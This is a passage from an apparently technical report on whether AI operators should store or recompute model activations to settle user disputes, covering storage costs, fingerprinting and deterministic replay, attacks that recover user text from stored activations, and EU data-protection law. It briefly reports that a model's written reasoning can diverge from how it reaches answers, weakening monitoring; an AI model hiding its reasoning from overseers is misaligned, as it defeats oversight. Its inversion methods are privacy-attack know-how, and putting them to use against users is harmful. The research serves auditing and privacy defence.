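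A rolling buffer would save everything for a short time and then overwrite it unless an alarm sounded. This would preserve the activations from just before the alarm, and it would also help if a user reported an answer straight away. The flash drives in one of the servers described earlier could hold about 40 minutes of full logs, but the server would rewrite them about 35 times a day. Manufacturers typically rate such drives for one to three rewrites a day over five years, so they might wear out within two to five months. A buffer that saved only one layer would wear the drives out much more slowly and could cover about 41 hours, but neither buffer would help with an answer reported sixty days later.

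The best option for late disputes is to log all conversations in high-stakes uses, because this does not depend on an alarm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) similarly suggest in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers could keep text logs for longer when agents help with financial decisions, can make purchases from users' accounts or encounter content about weapons.

If 1% of traffic fell into these categories, six months of single-layer activations would take up 26 PB. The operator could select whole services, such as a hospital's medical assistant, instead of judging each conversation. It would still miss medical questions that people asked a general chatbot, and the conversations it did log would be among the most private.

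### What incident investigators ask for

Researchers who study AI incidents have generally asked for less than COAI proposes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records of:

- prompts, system prompts and any outside information that the model received
- the model's written reasoning, responses and actions
- inputs and outputs of the software around the model, including its tools
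- model versions, random seeds and other settings

The list does not include activations. For serious incidents, the researchers instead propose giving investigators access to the same version of the model in the same software environment, so they can reconstruct what happened. An investigator with enough access could recompute the activations.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reaches its answer. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both points strengthen the case for examining activations, whether stored or recomputed.

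Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list activations as evidence in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. They rank activations and the KV cache as the types of evidence that disappear fastest, and describe recovering them with current tools as largely aspirational unless the operator prepared before the incident. They also ask for a verifiable record linking each output to the exact model version and settings that produced it. Without one, an investigator who reruns the model cannot be sure it is the same model.

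A user might also doubt that the operator had left the record unchanged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and *NovaFabric* (2026) describe agent recorders that use cryptography to reveal later changes, and an operator could protect activations the same way. But *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* compares a record produced by the operator to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. The record may be accurate and hard to alter afterwards, but readers still have to trust the operator who wrote it. The paper proposes adding evidence from secure hardware that the operator did not build, and having an independent party check that evidence.

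How long the operator keeps the text may matter more in practice than any of these refinements. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period, such as Anthropic's 30 days, that the developer can extend if an incident needs further investigation. Under a 30-day default, the operator would have deleted the disputed conversation a month before the user complained.

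## TOPLOC: keeping the text and a fingerprint, and recomputing the activations later

The main alternative to logging activations is to keep the text and replay it through the model later, but the operator then has to show that the recomputed activations match the ones behind the original answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that can help show this. Its intended users are customers who rent open-weight models and want to know whether the provider has secretly swapped in a cheaper one, but the same check works for a replay.

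### How the fingerprint works

Storing the activations themselves would be the obvious way to check a rerun. Ong and colleagues calculate that the last-layer activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take up 6.7 TB for Llama-3.1-70B. TOPLOC's fingerprints for the same text would take up about 3.3 GB. The method has four steps:

1. Once every 32 new tokens, the software finds the 128 values furthest from zero in the final-layer activations and notes their positions. It also does this once for the prompt.
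2. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value. Storing the pairs directly would take 6 bytes each, but the polynomial needs only 128 coefficients of 2 bytes. Another 2 bytes hold a number that keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers, for a total of 258 bytes.
3. To check the fingerprint, someone runs the model over the whole text in a single prefill and finds the 128 largest values again.
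4. The software puts each new position into the polynomial and compares the result with the new value.

The comparison allows for small differences. A 16-bit number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its leading digits. The rerun passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of at most 10 and a median of at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 127.

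TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

The fingerprint takes about 8 bytes per token, so the disputed 2,000-token conversation needs at most 16 KB in addition to its 8 KB of token numbers. An operator that handles a trillion tokens a day would need 2.2 PB of disk space, costing about $31,000, to store six months of text and fingerprints. This is less than a thousandth of the space a single-layer log would take.

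### What it detects and misses

Ong and colleagues report no errors in their tests, which mostly used models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. The table shows how many exponents differed in the worst cases.

| Rerun | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs | At most 20 |
| Same model with different attention software | At most 28 |
| Original run had an extra hidden instruction | At least 67 |
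| Different model | At least 125 |

The shortest hidden instruction told the model to praise tacos. This result is useful for disputes because it suggests that a replay without the system prompt would fail the check.

Ong and colleagues say that smaller changes, such as minor edits to the prompt or light additional training of the model, are harder to catch. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) later tested TOPLOC against attacks that included swapping names or adjectives in the prompt and adding noise to early layers, and it detected 82.59% of them. An operator can catch some of the changes TOPLOC misses by using ordinary hashes of the tokens and the weights, which change if even one token or weight does.

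More fundamentally, a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A cheaper model could write the answer, and the provider could then run the advertised model over it to produce a valid fingerprint. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose checking the choice of tokens as well. Software usually picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider saves the seed, someone can repeat the random choices and see whether the model picks the same tokens. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. The seed takes up only a few bytes per conversation, so there is little reason not to keep it.

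Karvonen and colleagues also offer a simpler fingerprint. The software multiplies the activation by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to a few numbers, and later measures how far these are from the numbers computed the same way in the rerun. This matches TOPLOC's accuracy with 25–75% less data.

### Why a replay does not match exactly

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and several things affect how it splits them.

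One is the batch, because inference servers choose faster or slower routines depending on how many tokens they are processing, so other users' requests can change the rounding in a conversation. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) changed only the other requests in a batch and found that ordinary batching produced the same text 52.59% of the time, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

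Hardware and software also affect the output. Qi and colleagues ran the same request repeatedly on an H100 with its default attention software and nothing else in the batch, and got different answers. At the 280th token, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs, which was enough to change which token the model chose.

According to *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), replaying in prefill also changes how attention groups its sums. A server that processes 100 tokens in prefill and writes 50 more in decode groups them differently than if it had processed all 150 in prefill.

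The largest jumps probably come from expert routing. Kimi K2 and many other large models are mixtures of experts, in which most layers contain many feed-forward networks and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the token then passes through different weights. Some systems also limit how many tokens each expert can take, so other users' text can affect the choice directly. Ong and colleagues tested only models without experts. Karvonen and colleagues included one with experts and found more harmless variation in it, which made small faults harder to detect.

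An operator can avoid this problem by recording the router's choices and forcing the replay to follow them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing providers that does this, recording the chosen experts and tokens at every step. It estimates that even the largest open-weight models need only about 1 KB per token. Kimi K2, for example, picks 8 of 384 experts in each of 60 layers. At 2 bytes per choice, that is 960 bytes per token, or 1.9 MB for the disputed conversation. At a trillion tokens a day, six months of these choices would take up about 175 PB, a fifteenth of the size of a single-layer log. This is still far more than the text, so an operator might record the choices only for high-stakes services.

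### How much the differences change a probe's verdict

A replay uses the saved tokens, so a rounding difference cannot change the text, as it can when the answer is generated again. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) provides evidence that this matters. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed the batch size or the numerical precision and counted how many individual verdicts changed.

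| Activations the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% |
| Generated tokens, same text in both runs | 0.12–0.15% |
| 20th generated token, different text | 12.9% |

A replay is most like the middle row. Using a different batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations by about 1%, but this changed a verdict only when the score was already close to the threshold. An investigator can therefore put some trust in a replayed score far from the threshold, but should treat a close one as undecided.

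These rates may be too optimistic for a deception probe on a frontier model. Khatri used easy tasks, batches of at most 16 and no mixture-of-experts models, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive. The study also compared only runs that generated their text in decode, so it did not test whether activations recomputed in prefill match the originals. An operator could measure that difference on its own model by saving activations from a small sample of live conversations, then running the same text through prefill and comparing the results.

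### Making the replay exact

An operator can also remove the differences by fixing the order of the additions. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published GPU routines that give each request the same result whatever else is in the batch. SGLang and vLLM, the inference servers described earlier, now have deterministic modes based on this idea.

The early routines were slow. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 63% drop in peak speed for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work. When one request in a batch needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slow routines, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) also traces most of the delay to matrix multiplication and attention. It argues that many standard routines already give consistent results if the batch always has the same shape, so a server can keep using them and pad the batch with empty slots to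 hold its shape constant.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Detent keeps the fast routines but stops the server from switching between them as the batch changes. BlockLock fixes the shape of the batch and the protected request's place in it.

| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | 1.67–10.3 times the normal time per token |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token |
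| BlockLock, faster version | 0.5–0.8% more time than ordinary batching in PyTorch |

The BlockLock figure comes from a simpler setup than a commercial server, with models of at most 14 billion parameters. Xin and colleagues tested Detent on models of up to 70 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model. They also generated 512 answers on each of three models and processed the finished text again, and the token probabilities matched to the last bit every time. This is good evidence that prefill can reproduce what a model computed in decode, although the test compared only the final outputs, not every layer.

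Detent's guarantee holds only for the same model, software, GPUs and settings. Sixty days later, the operator would still need a server with the same setup, which could be hard to provide if it had since upgraded its hardware.

### Whether to store or recompute

The full log for a million tokens of Kimi K2 takes up 874 GB. At the prices used earlier, keeping it for six months would cost $105 in standard storage ($20 per terabyte per month) or $5.24 in archive storage ($1 per terabyte per month).

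Recomputing the activations takes one prefill. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which includes a profit. At Goodfire's speed, eight GPUs would need 71 seconds to process a million tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking, which would cost about 48 cents if each GPU rents for $3 an hour. The following comparison uses the higher figure, $2, which favours storage.

| Record of a million tokens | Cost for six months | Equivalent number of replays |
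|---|---|---|
| All 61 layers, standard storage | $105 | 52 |
| All 61 layers, archive storage | $5.24 | 2.6 |
| One layer, standard storage | $1.72 | 0.86 |
| One layer, archive storage | $0.09 | 0.04 |
| Text and fingerprint, standard storage | $0.0014 | 0.0007 |

Replay is therefore cheaper than a full log even if users dispute every conversation. A single-layer log in archive storage would be cheaper than replay if users disputed more than about 4% of conversations, or more than about 18% at the lower replay cost.

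The real share is probably far smaller. Suppose users dispute one conversation in 10,000. An operator that handles a trillion tokens a day would then replay 100 million tokens, which would cost $200 a day and occupy one eight-GPU server for about two hours. Archive storage for a single layer's activations would cost about $86,000 a day.

This assumes that the model is already running. If the operator had to load a retired model and keep eight GPUs occupied for an hour, one dispute would cost $24 instead of a fraction of a cent. With one dispute per 10,000 conversations, that would add $1.20 per million tokens served, more than the cost of archiving one layer. The operator can avoid most of this cost by replaying disputed conversations in batches.

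Exact determinism also looks more expensive than storage. At the earlier price of $3.40 to $6.80 per million tokens, a 4% increase in computing costs would add roughly 14 to 27 cents per million, if costs are close to prices. Archiving a single-layer log for six months costs 9 cents per million. An operator that wants determinism only for disputes would probably do better to accept small differences, or to store one layer for the most important conversations.

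Estimates of how much a replay saves by avoiding decode vary widely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, estimate that a rerun takes about 1% of the original computation. Karvonen and colleagues say that prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode, which implies a figure of 20–33%. The comparison above does not depend on either estimate.

### What the operator has to keep

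The operator should record the exact weights and their numerical precision, and everything the model read, including the system prompt, tool results and any images. It should also record the serving software and its settings, the type and number of GPUs, and any steering, meaning changes the operator made to the activations while the model ran.

The model's input at each turn can differ from the final transcript. Many services remove the model's written reasoning from earlier turns or shorten a long conversation, so the model may have answered the fifth message without seeing everything before it in the transcript. The operator would then have to replay that turn separately, using the input the model received.

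Weights are cheap to store. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 TB, which costs about $20 a month in standard storage. Even if the operator released a new version every week, keeping six months of versions would cost about $520 a month.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights should therefore still be available for a dispute after sixty days, and probably for one after several years. But the commitment does not include keeping a retired model running or letting outsiders use it. A replay also requires compatible software. The Hugging Face case showed that even a developer's own researchers can lose access to a model soon after an incident.

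### Who runs the replay

The operator usually has the only copy of the weights, so it has to do the recomputation, but it has an interest in the result. If it creates the fingerprint after a complaint, it could change the text first and compute a fingerprint to match. To prevent this, it should give the user a hash of the text, the fingerprint and the model version along with each answer. The user could then check whether the record the operator later produces matches the hash.

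Wang and colleagues propose choosing several independent verifiers at random. Each commits to its own results before the system reveals which values it will check, so a verifier cannot skip the work and copy another's results. This suits open-weight models, which many people can run, but the developer of a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to outside verifiers.

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for closed models. The provider publishes a hash of its model, and each user receives a hash of the choices recorded while the model generated the answer. If an auditor requests a check, the provider recomputes the answer inside secure hardware, which confirms the result without revealing the weights. Keeping the records slowed the tested models by at most 1%. A check takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original computation, which is acceptable for an occasional dispute.

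However, IMMACULATE is meant to catch providers that cheat often. It flagged only 1.3–10.3% of individual responses that the provider had computed at lower precision than promised, and it relies on auditing about 3,000 requests to reveal a pattern. A clean result for one disputed conversation would therefore be weak evidence that the provider had used the promised precision. IMMACULATE did better when the provider used a smaller model, flagging 42–99% of responses.

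TensorCommitments instead has the provider commit to the residual stream at every layer, using about 2 bytes per token. A verifier then asks for selected values and checks them in 12 milliseconds, without a GPU or a full rerun. Baser and colleagues report that it detected 96.02% of attacks. But the commitment is to exact values, so the provider would need either the stored activations or a bit-exact replay to answer a challenge sixty days later.

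### When stored activations are still better

Storing the activations is the only option if the weights will not be available later. A developer might withdraw a model that a business rents, for example, or never allow an outside investigator to run it. A probe trained beforehand would still work on a log of a single layer's activations.

Activations saved during the original run are also better evidence of a fault that a replay cannot reproduce. If a GPU made an error while generating the original answer, a rerun on working hardware would show what the model should have computed. The fingerprint might reveal the mismatch, but it holds too little information to recover the original activations.

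Storing activations can also be cheaper than recomputing them when researchers use the same conversations repeatedly. Keeping one layer in standard storage for six months costs $1.72 per million tokens, which is less than one replay at $2 or four replays at 48 cents each. This applies to the calibration sets that researchers need for testing probes, because they know in advance which conversations they will want.

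An operator might also consider storing activations because a law or contract prevents it from keeping the text. That would work only if nobody could recover the text from the activations.

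## SIPIT: recovering a user's text from stored activations

If an operator deletes a conversation but keeps its activations, researchers can still recover the text from them, a process known as inversion. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that uses this fact to reconstruct a prompt exactly.

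### Why different prompts leave different activations

Many steps inside a transformer lose information. Rescaling a vector to a standard length, for example, gives the same result for two vectors that differ only in length. Researchers had therefore often assumed that two different prompts could produce the same activations.

The theorem concerns the activation of a prompt's last token, r(s). If s and s′ are different prompts, then with probability one

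r(s) ≠ r(s′)

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. Transformers consist of very smooth functions, so this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
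2. Find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first possibility. One way is to make an attention head look almost entirely at the first token where the prompts differ.
3. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume.
4. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot squash a region with volume onto that set. Training therefore does not create matches either.

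A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and the result therefore holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found none with matching activations. They counted two activations as a match if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

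### How SIPIT recovers the text

SIPIT needs the model's weights and the activation of every token at one layer. A single-layer log contains those activations, and the operator already has the weights.

The algorithm works because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token's activation therefore depends on that token alone, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces a matching activation. It then keeps that token fixed and does the same for the second, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V attempts. In practice it needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

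| Model | Test | Tokens recovered | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 seconds |

On the two larger models, SIPIT tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary to recover each token. A tenth of the GPT-2 prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not rely on the text making sense.

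These prompts are much shorter than the disputed conversation. At Llama's speed of 55 seconds per token, 2,000 tokens would take about 30 hours on one A100 GPU.

For a model the size of Kimi K2, trying every token at every position would take 320 million attempts, which is a rough upper limit. If one eight-GPU server could test candidates as fast as Goodfire's servers processed text, this would take about six hours and cost about $150 at $3 per GPU-hour. Trying the tokens to which the model assigns high probability would be much faster, especially for the answer, which the model generated. Recovering one chosen person's conversation would therefore be inexpensive, although inverting a whole service's log would still be expensive.

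Nobody in the studies described here tested a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2, whose sensitivity to rounding might make matching less reliable.

### Longer prompts and added noise

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered much longer prompts. One attacker they consider is an auditor who is allowed to read activations for safety checks but secretly keeps copies and inverts them later. An activation log would create this opportunity.

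Their main method works on the whole prompt at once. It searches for embeddings that would produce the observed activations, then replaces each with the nearest real token. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, it recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 87%, which here combines the share of the original tokens recovered with the share of recovered tokens that were correct. The errors often left the meaning clear. In one mental-health prompt, for instance, the method confused "friend" with "boyfriend".

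Taking activations from a later layer offered only limited protection. The next table gives results for prompts of up to 63 tokens on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers.

| Layer | F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 8 | 83% | 48% |
| 16 | 69% | 32% |
| 24 | 75% | 27% |
| 32 | 56% | 4% |

Size did not protect the text either, since the method reached 88% on mental-health prompts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

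An attacker without the weights can train a second model to translate activations into text. Training it requires activations for text the attacker already knows, which an auditor might be able to obtain. On the 70-billion-parameter model, this attack scored 91% on mental-health prompts but only 60% on coding prompts, which were less like the second model's training data.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether changing the activations would stop the second attack. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, to measure how much the changes hurt the model's performance.

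| Change | Model's exam score | Recovery of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Slightly lower | Almost unaffected |
| Light noise in the input embeddings | Below 40% | Almost unaffected |
| Setting at least 70% of the activation to zero at random | About chance | Meaning still largely preserved |
| Heavy noise in the input embeddings | About chance | Attack mostly failed |

Noise therefore ruined the model's answers at levels too low to protect the text. But even the lowest level of differential privacy noise tested was enough to stop the first attack, which searches for matching embeddings.

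An operator could add noise only to the logged copy of the activations, which these tests did not try. Dong and colleagues changed activations that the model still needed to finish its answer. Noise in the logged copy would not affect users, but it would make probes less accurate. The operator would have to measure whether probes still worked with enough noise to prevent inversion.

### Which words are hardest to recover

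In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski looked more closely at failures. They used gradients to search for a prompt's tokens one at a time, given GPT-2 Small's last-layer activations. With their standard settings, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Searching longer and checking up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%.

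Most errors involved punctuation and very common words, such as "the" and "of". The embeddings of common words lie close together, so a small error in the search can lead to the wrong word. The embeddings of names, digits and technical terms lie further apart, and these were easier to recover. This is bad for privacy, because text with errors in its common words can still reveal a person's name and diagnosis.

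The attacker can also check the recovered text without seeing the original, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the stored ones. The difference is about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct prompts than for incorrect ones.

SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token. The new method, at its best settings, recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. Słowikowski and Majewski did not test defences, longer prompts or larger models.

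### Objections from rounding and finite precision

The injectivity theorem assumes numbers with unlimited precision, but real transformers work with a finite number of bits, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*

Finite precision limits how many prompts the last token's activation can distinguish. In Kimi K2, that activation has 7,168 numbers of 16 bits each, or 114,688 bits. Identifying one of 160,000 tokens takes about 17.3 bits, so some prompts longer than about 6,600 tokens must share an activation, whatever the theorem implies for numbers with unlimited precision.

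The objection is weak against SIPIT, which reads an activation for every token. Once it has recovered the earlier tokens, it only has to use each activation to pick one token from 160,000 candidates.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) raises a different concern, that a search over arbitrary inputs may find one that approximately reproduces a model's output but does not resemble the original input. Słowikowski and Majewski saw a version of this when their search closely matched an activation but then settled on the wrong token. Restricting the search to real tokens largely solves the problem, and the 2026 paper accepts that language models are invertible under that restriction.

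Rounding the stored activations might seem more promising. Suppose the closest two activations in a collection are a distance m apart and each has d numbers. Rounding to multiples of a step δ moves each number by at most δ/2 and the whole activation by at most √d × δ/2. Two activations can become identical only if together they move at least m, so rounding cannot merge them if

δ < m / √d

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested this on last-token activations from a collection of film reviews and web text. Rounding to 8 bits produced no identical pairs. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly at deeper layers.

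An operator that stores 8-bit activations to halve its log size should therefore not expect any privacy benefit. Even if a few pairs match at 4 bits, most text would still be distinguishable. Lossless compression, like Goodfire's, gives no protection because anyone with the file can reverse it.

### What each kind of record exposes

The next table compares records for Kimi K2, assuming that the attacker has the weights and can identify the probe or SAE that produced the record. The text takes about 17 bits per token. The entries for features and scores are estimates based on how those records work, not results of attacks.

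| Record | Size in bits | Text an attacker could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 7 million per token | Nearly all, probably most easily from the early layers |
| Single-layer log | 114,688 per token | Nearly all |
| Last token's activation only | 114,688 per conversation | Possibly all, but with no efficient method yet |
| 100 SAE features per token | 4,800 per token | Probably most |
| One probe score per token | 32 per token | Perhaps some |
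| One probe score per conversation | 32 per conversation | Almost none |

Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovering a prompt from the last token's activation is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work. The disputed conversation takes about 34,600 bits to store as text, so it could fit in that activation.

Storing SAE features instead of activations may not protect the user's text, because an attacker could adapt SIPIT to compute the features for each candidate token and compare those. Features averaged over a whole turn would be harder to invert but could still reveal the turn's subject. Written descriptions may need no inversion, because anyone can read them.

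Even a score for each token helps an attacker narrow down the text. Suppose that, because of rounding differences, a rerun can reproduce a score only to within 1% of its range. If scores are spread evenly, each one would reduce 160,000 candidates to about 1,600, and the attacker could then favor words that fit the sentence. But a wrong guess would affect every later token, so the attacker might recover only fragments.

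One score for the whole conversation has 32 bits, less than it takes to identify two tokens, so it reveals almost none of the wording. But an operator could still infer something about the user from a high score on a probe for self-harm or cyberattacks, and treat them differently because of it, even though the score may be wrong. Dong and colleagues also cite research showing that activations can indicate emotion, so a probe could record a user's apparent distress without keeping any of their words.

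### Whether activations and scores are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. According to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB CJEU's contextual approach to pseudonymised data*, this includes opinions as well as facts. A conversation linked to a user's account would normally count as personal data.

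Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should carry the same legal duties as the prompts behind them. They distinguish their argument from one in a 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, which held that a model's parameters are not personal data. That paper dealt with training data absorbed into the weights, not activations computed from a user's message. Their argument is not a legal ruling, but activations fit the definition of personal data well, since the operator can turn them back into the user's words.

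A recent ruling helps with the harder case, in which the operator removes account details before sharing the activations. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte would need separate information to identify who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about the transfer.

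The Court of Justice ruled on the dispute, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in all cases. It depends on whether the person holding it can identify someone.
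- For the duty to inform people, what matters is whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them at that time.

In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, Chiara (2025) calls this a relative approach because the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The case involved a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data identically to the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

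Activations linked to accounts are therefore very likely personal data for the operator, which has both the accounts and the weights. They might not be personal data for an outside auditor who receives them without account details. But an auditor who can invert them may recover text containing names, addresses or a story that identifies someone, and anyone can download the weights needed for inversion if the model is open-weight. Under the third finding, the operator would also have to tell users that auditors may receive their data, even if the auditors could not identify those users.

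A misuse score linked to an account is an inference about the account's owner, so it is probably personal data too. A deception score is a less clear case because it describes the model's answer. However, an operator that uses it to decide a user's complaint would be wise to treat it as personal data.

The definition could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. The EDPS and the board of national data protection authorities had also opposed the Commission's version. The existing definition still applied at that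 point because the European Parliament had yet to agree its position, which it must do before negotiations on the final text can begin.

### How much an operator may keep, and for how long

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. An operator that logs activations to settle disputes would have to explain why text and a fingerprint are not enough. This would be hard for a full log of all traffic but easier for a single-layer log of a medical service, particularly if the operator had evidence that replay does not work for its model.

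The regulation also requires operators to delete or anonymize personal data once they no longer need it for that purpose. Keeping activations for sixty days could be reasonable if many complaints arrive within that time, but it would be much harder to defend keeping them indefinitely because better tools might appear.

### What happens when a user asks for erasure

Suppose that on day 20 the user in the running example asks the operator to erase the conversation. The operator deletes the text and the token numbers but keeps a single-layer log.

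If the log still contains an account or conversation number, the operator has not erased the user's data, because it can find the activations and recover the text from them. Deleting the number makes the activations harder to find but does not make them anonymous, because someone could still recover the text and might recognise the user from it.

To honour the request properly, the operator would have to delete the activations and any token-level features, written descriptions and scores linked to the user, and deal with copies in backups. If the conversation was part of a calibration set for probes, the operator would have to remove it from that set too. The case for deleting the trained probe is weaker, since its few thousand weights combine information from many conversations.

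Deduplication complicates the deletion because, if the operator stored the activations for a shared opening only once, the records of other conversations still rely on them. The operator can keep those activations if the opening contains only the service's standard instructions, but not if it contains the user's own words.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to establish or defend legal claims. If the user had already complained by day 20, the operator might have grounds to keep the conversation until the dispute ended. The chance that a user will complain someday would be a weak reason to refuse every request. A court order to preserve data would raise separate questions.

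If no exception applies and the operator erases everything, it will have no evidence of its own when the user disputes the answer on day 60. The operator should explain this consequence of the user's choice before carrying out the request.

People mentioned in the conversation may also have rights. For example, if the user described a former partner's illness, the partner might ask what the operator held about them. The operator could search saved text for a name, but to search activations it would have to invert them or build another tool. Deleting the text and keeping the activations could therefore make these requests harder to answer.

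### Which protections help

As with OpenAI's prompt cache, encryption protects the log from thieves but not from an employee or auditor who has permission to decrypt it.

Encrypting each conversation's activations with a separate key narrows access and makes deletion easier. Destroying the key makes every copy of that conversation's activations unreadable, including those in backups, as long as no copy of the key survives. An operator that handles a trillion tokens a day in 2,000-token conversations would generate about 16 GB of 32-byte keys a day, a tiny fraction of the size of the log itself.

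The operator could also give the user part of the key, so that neither side could open the record alone. This would suit disputes that users start. But the operator could not use the log to investigate its own model without the user's help, and a user who lost their part of the key would lose the evidence.

Keeping the weights and the activations under separate control helps against a thief who gets only one of them. SIPIT needs the weights, but Dong and colleagues' trained attack might work without them if the thief could collect suitable examples. Separate control provides very little protection for an open-weight model.

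Deleting logs sooner reduces the damage from any breach, because the log holds fewer conversations at a time. Cutting retention from six months to sixty days removes about two-thirds of them, but it doesn't protect data that someone has already copied.

Access logs have a similar limit. They can show who copied the activations and may discourage misuse, but an auditor can invert the copies elsewhere without leaving any further trace.

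A stronger approach would be to run the probe where the data is stored. Dong and colleagues recommend secure hardware that keeps a computation private even from the machine's owner. An auditor could submit a probe to run on this hardware and receive only the scores. The operator would have to check the probe first, since a malicious one could return enough information to reconstruct the text.

### Whether activations are worse than the text

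If an operator already keeps the text of conversations, storing the activations adds little privacy risk as long as both records have the same protections and deletion date. Someone who can read a conversation gains little by recovering its text from the activations, and someone who also has the weights can recompute the activations anyway.

The argument fails if the operator keeps the activations longer than the text. An operator that deletes text after 30 days and activations after 60 has in effect kept the text for 60 days, because the text can be recovered from the activations. For the same reason, storing activations would break a promise of zero data retention.

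Removing a patient's name from a transcript does not remove it from activations computed beforehand, and Słowikowski and Majewski found that names are among the easiest words to recover. To remove the name, the operator would have to delete the original activations and, if it still wanted a log, run the edited text through the model. The new activations would not be an exact record of the original answer.

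Someone who does not have the model can also learn more from the activations than from the text. An auditor with a suitable probe could learn what the model inferred about a user's mood or health, even if the user never mentioned either. The auditor could not compute those inferences from the transcript alone.

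## The New York Times v. OpenAI: what courts can do with logs that exist

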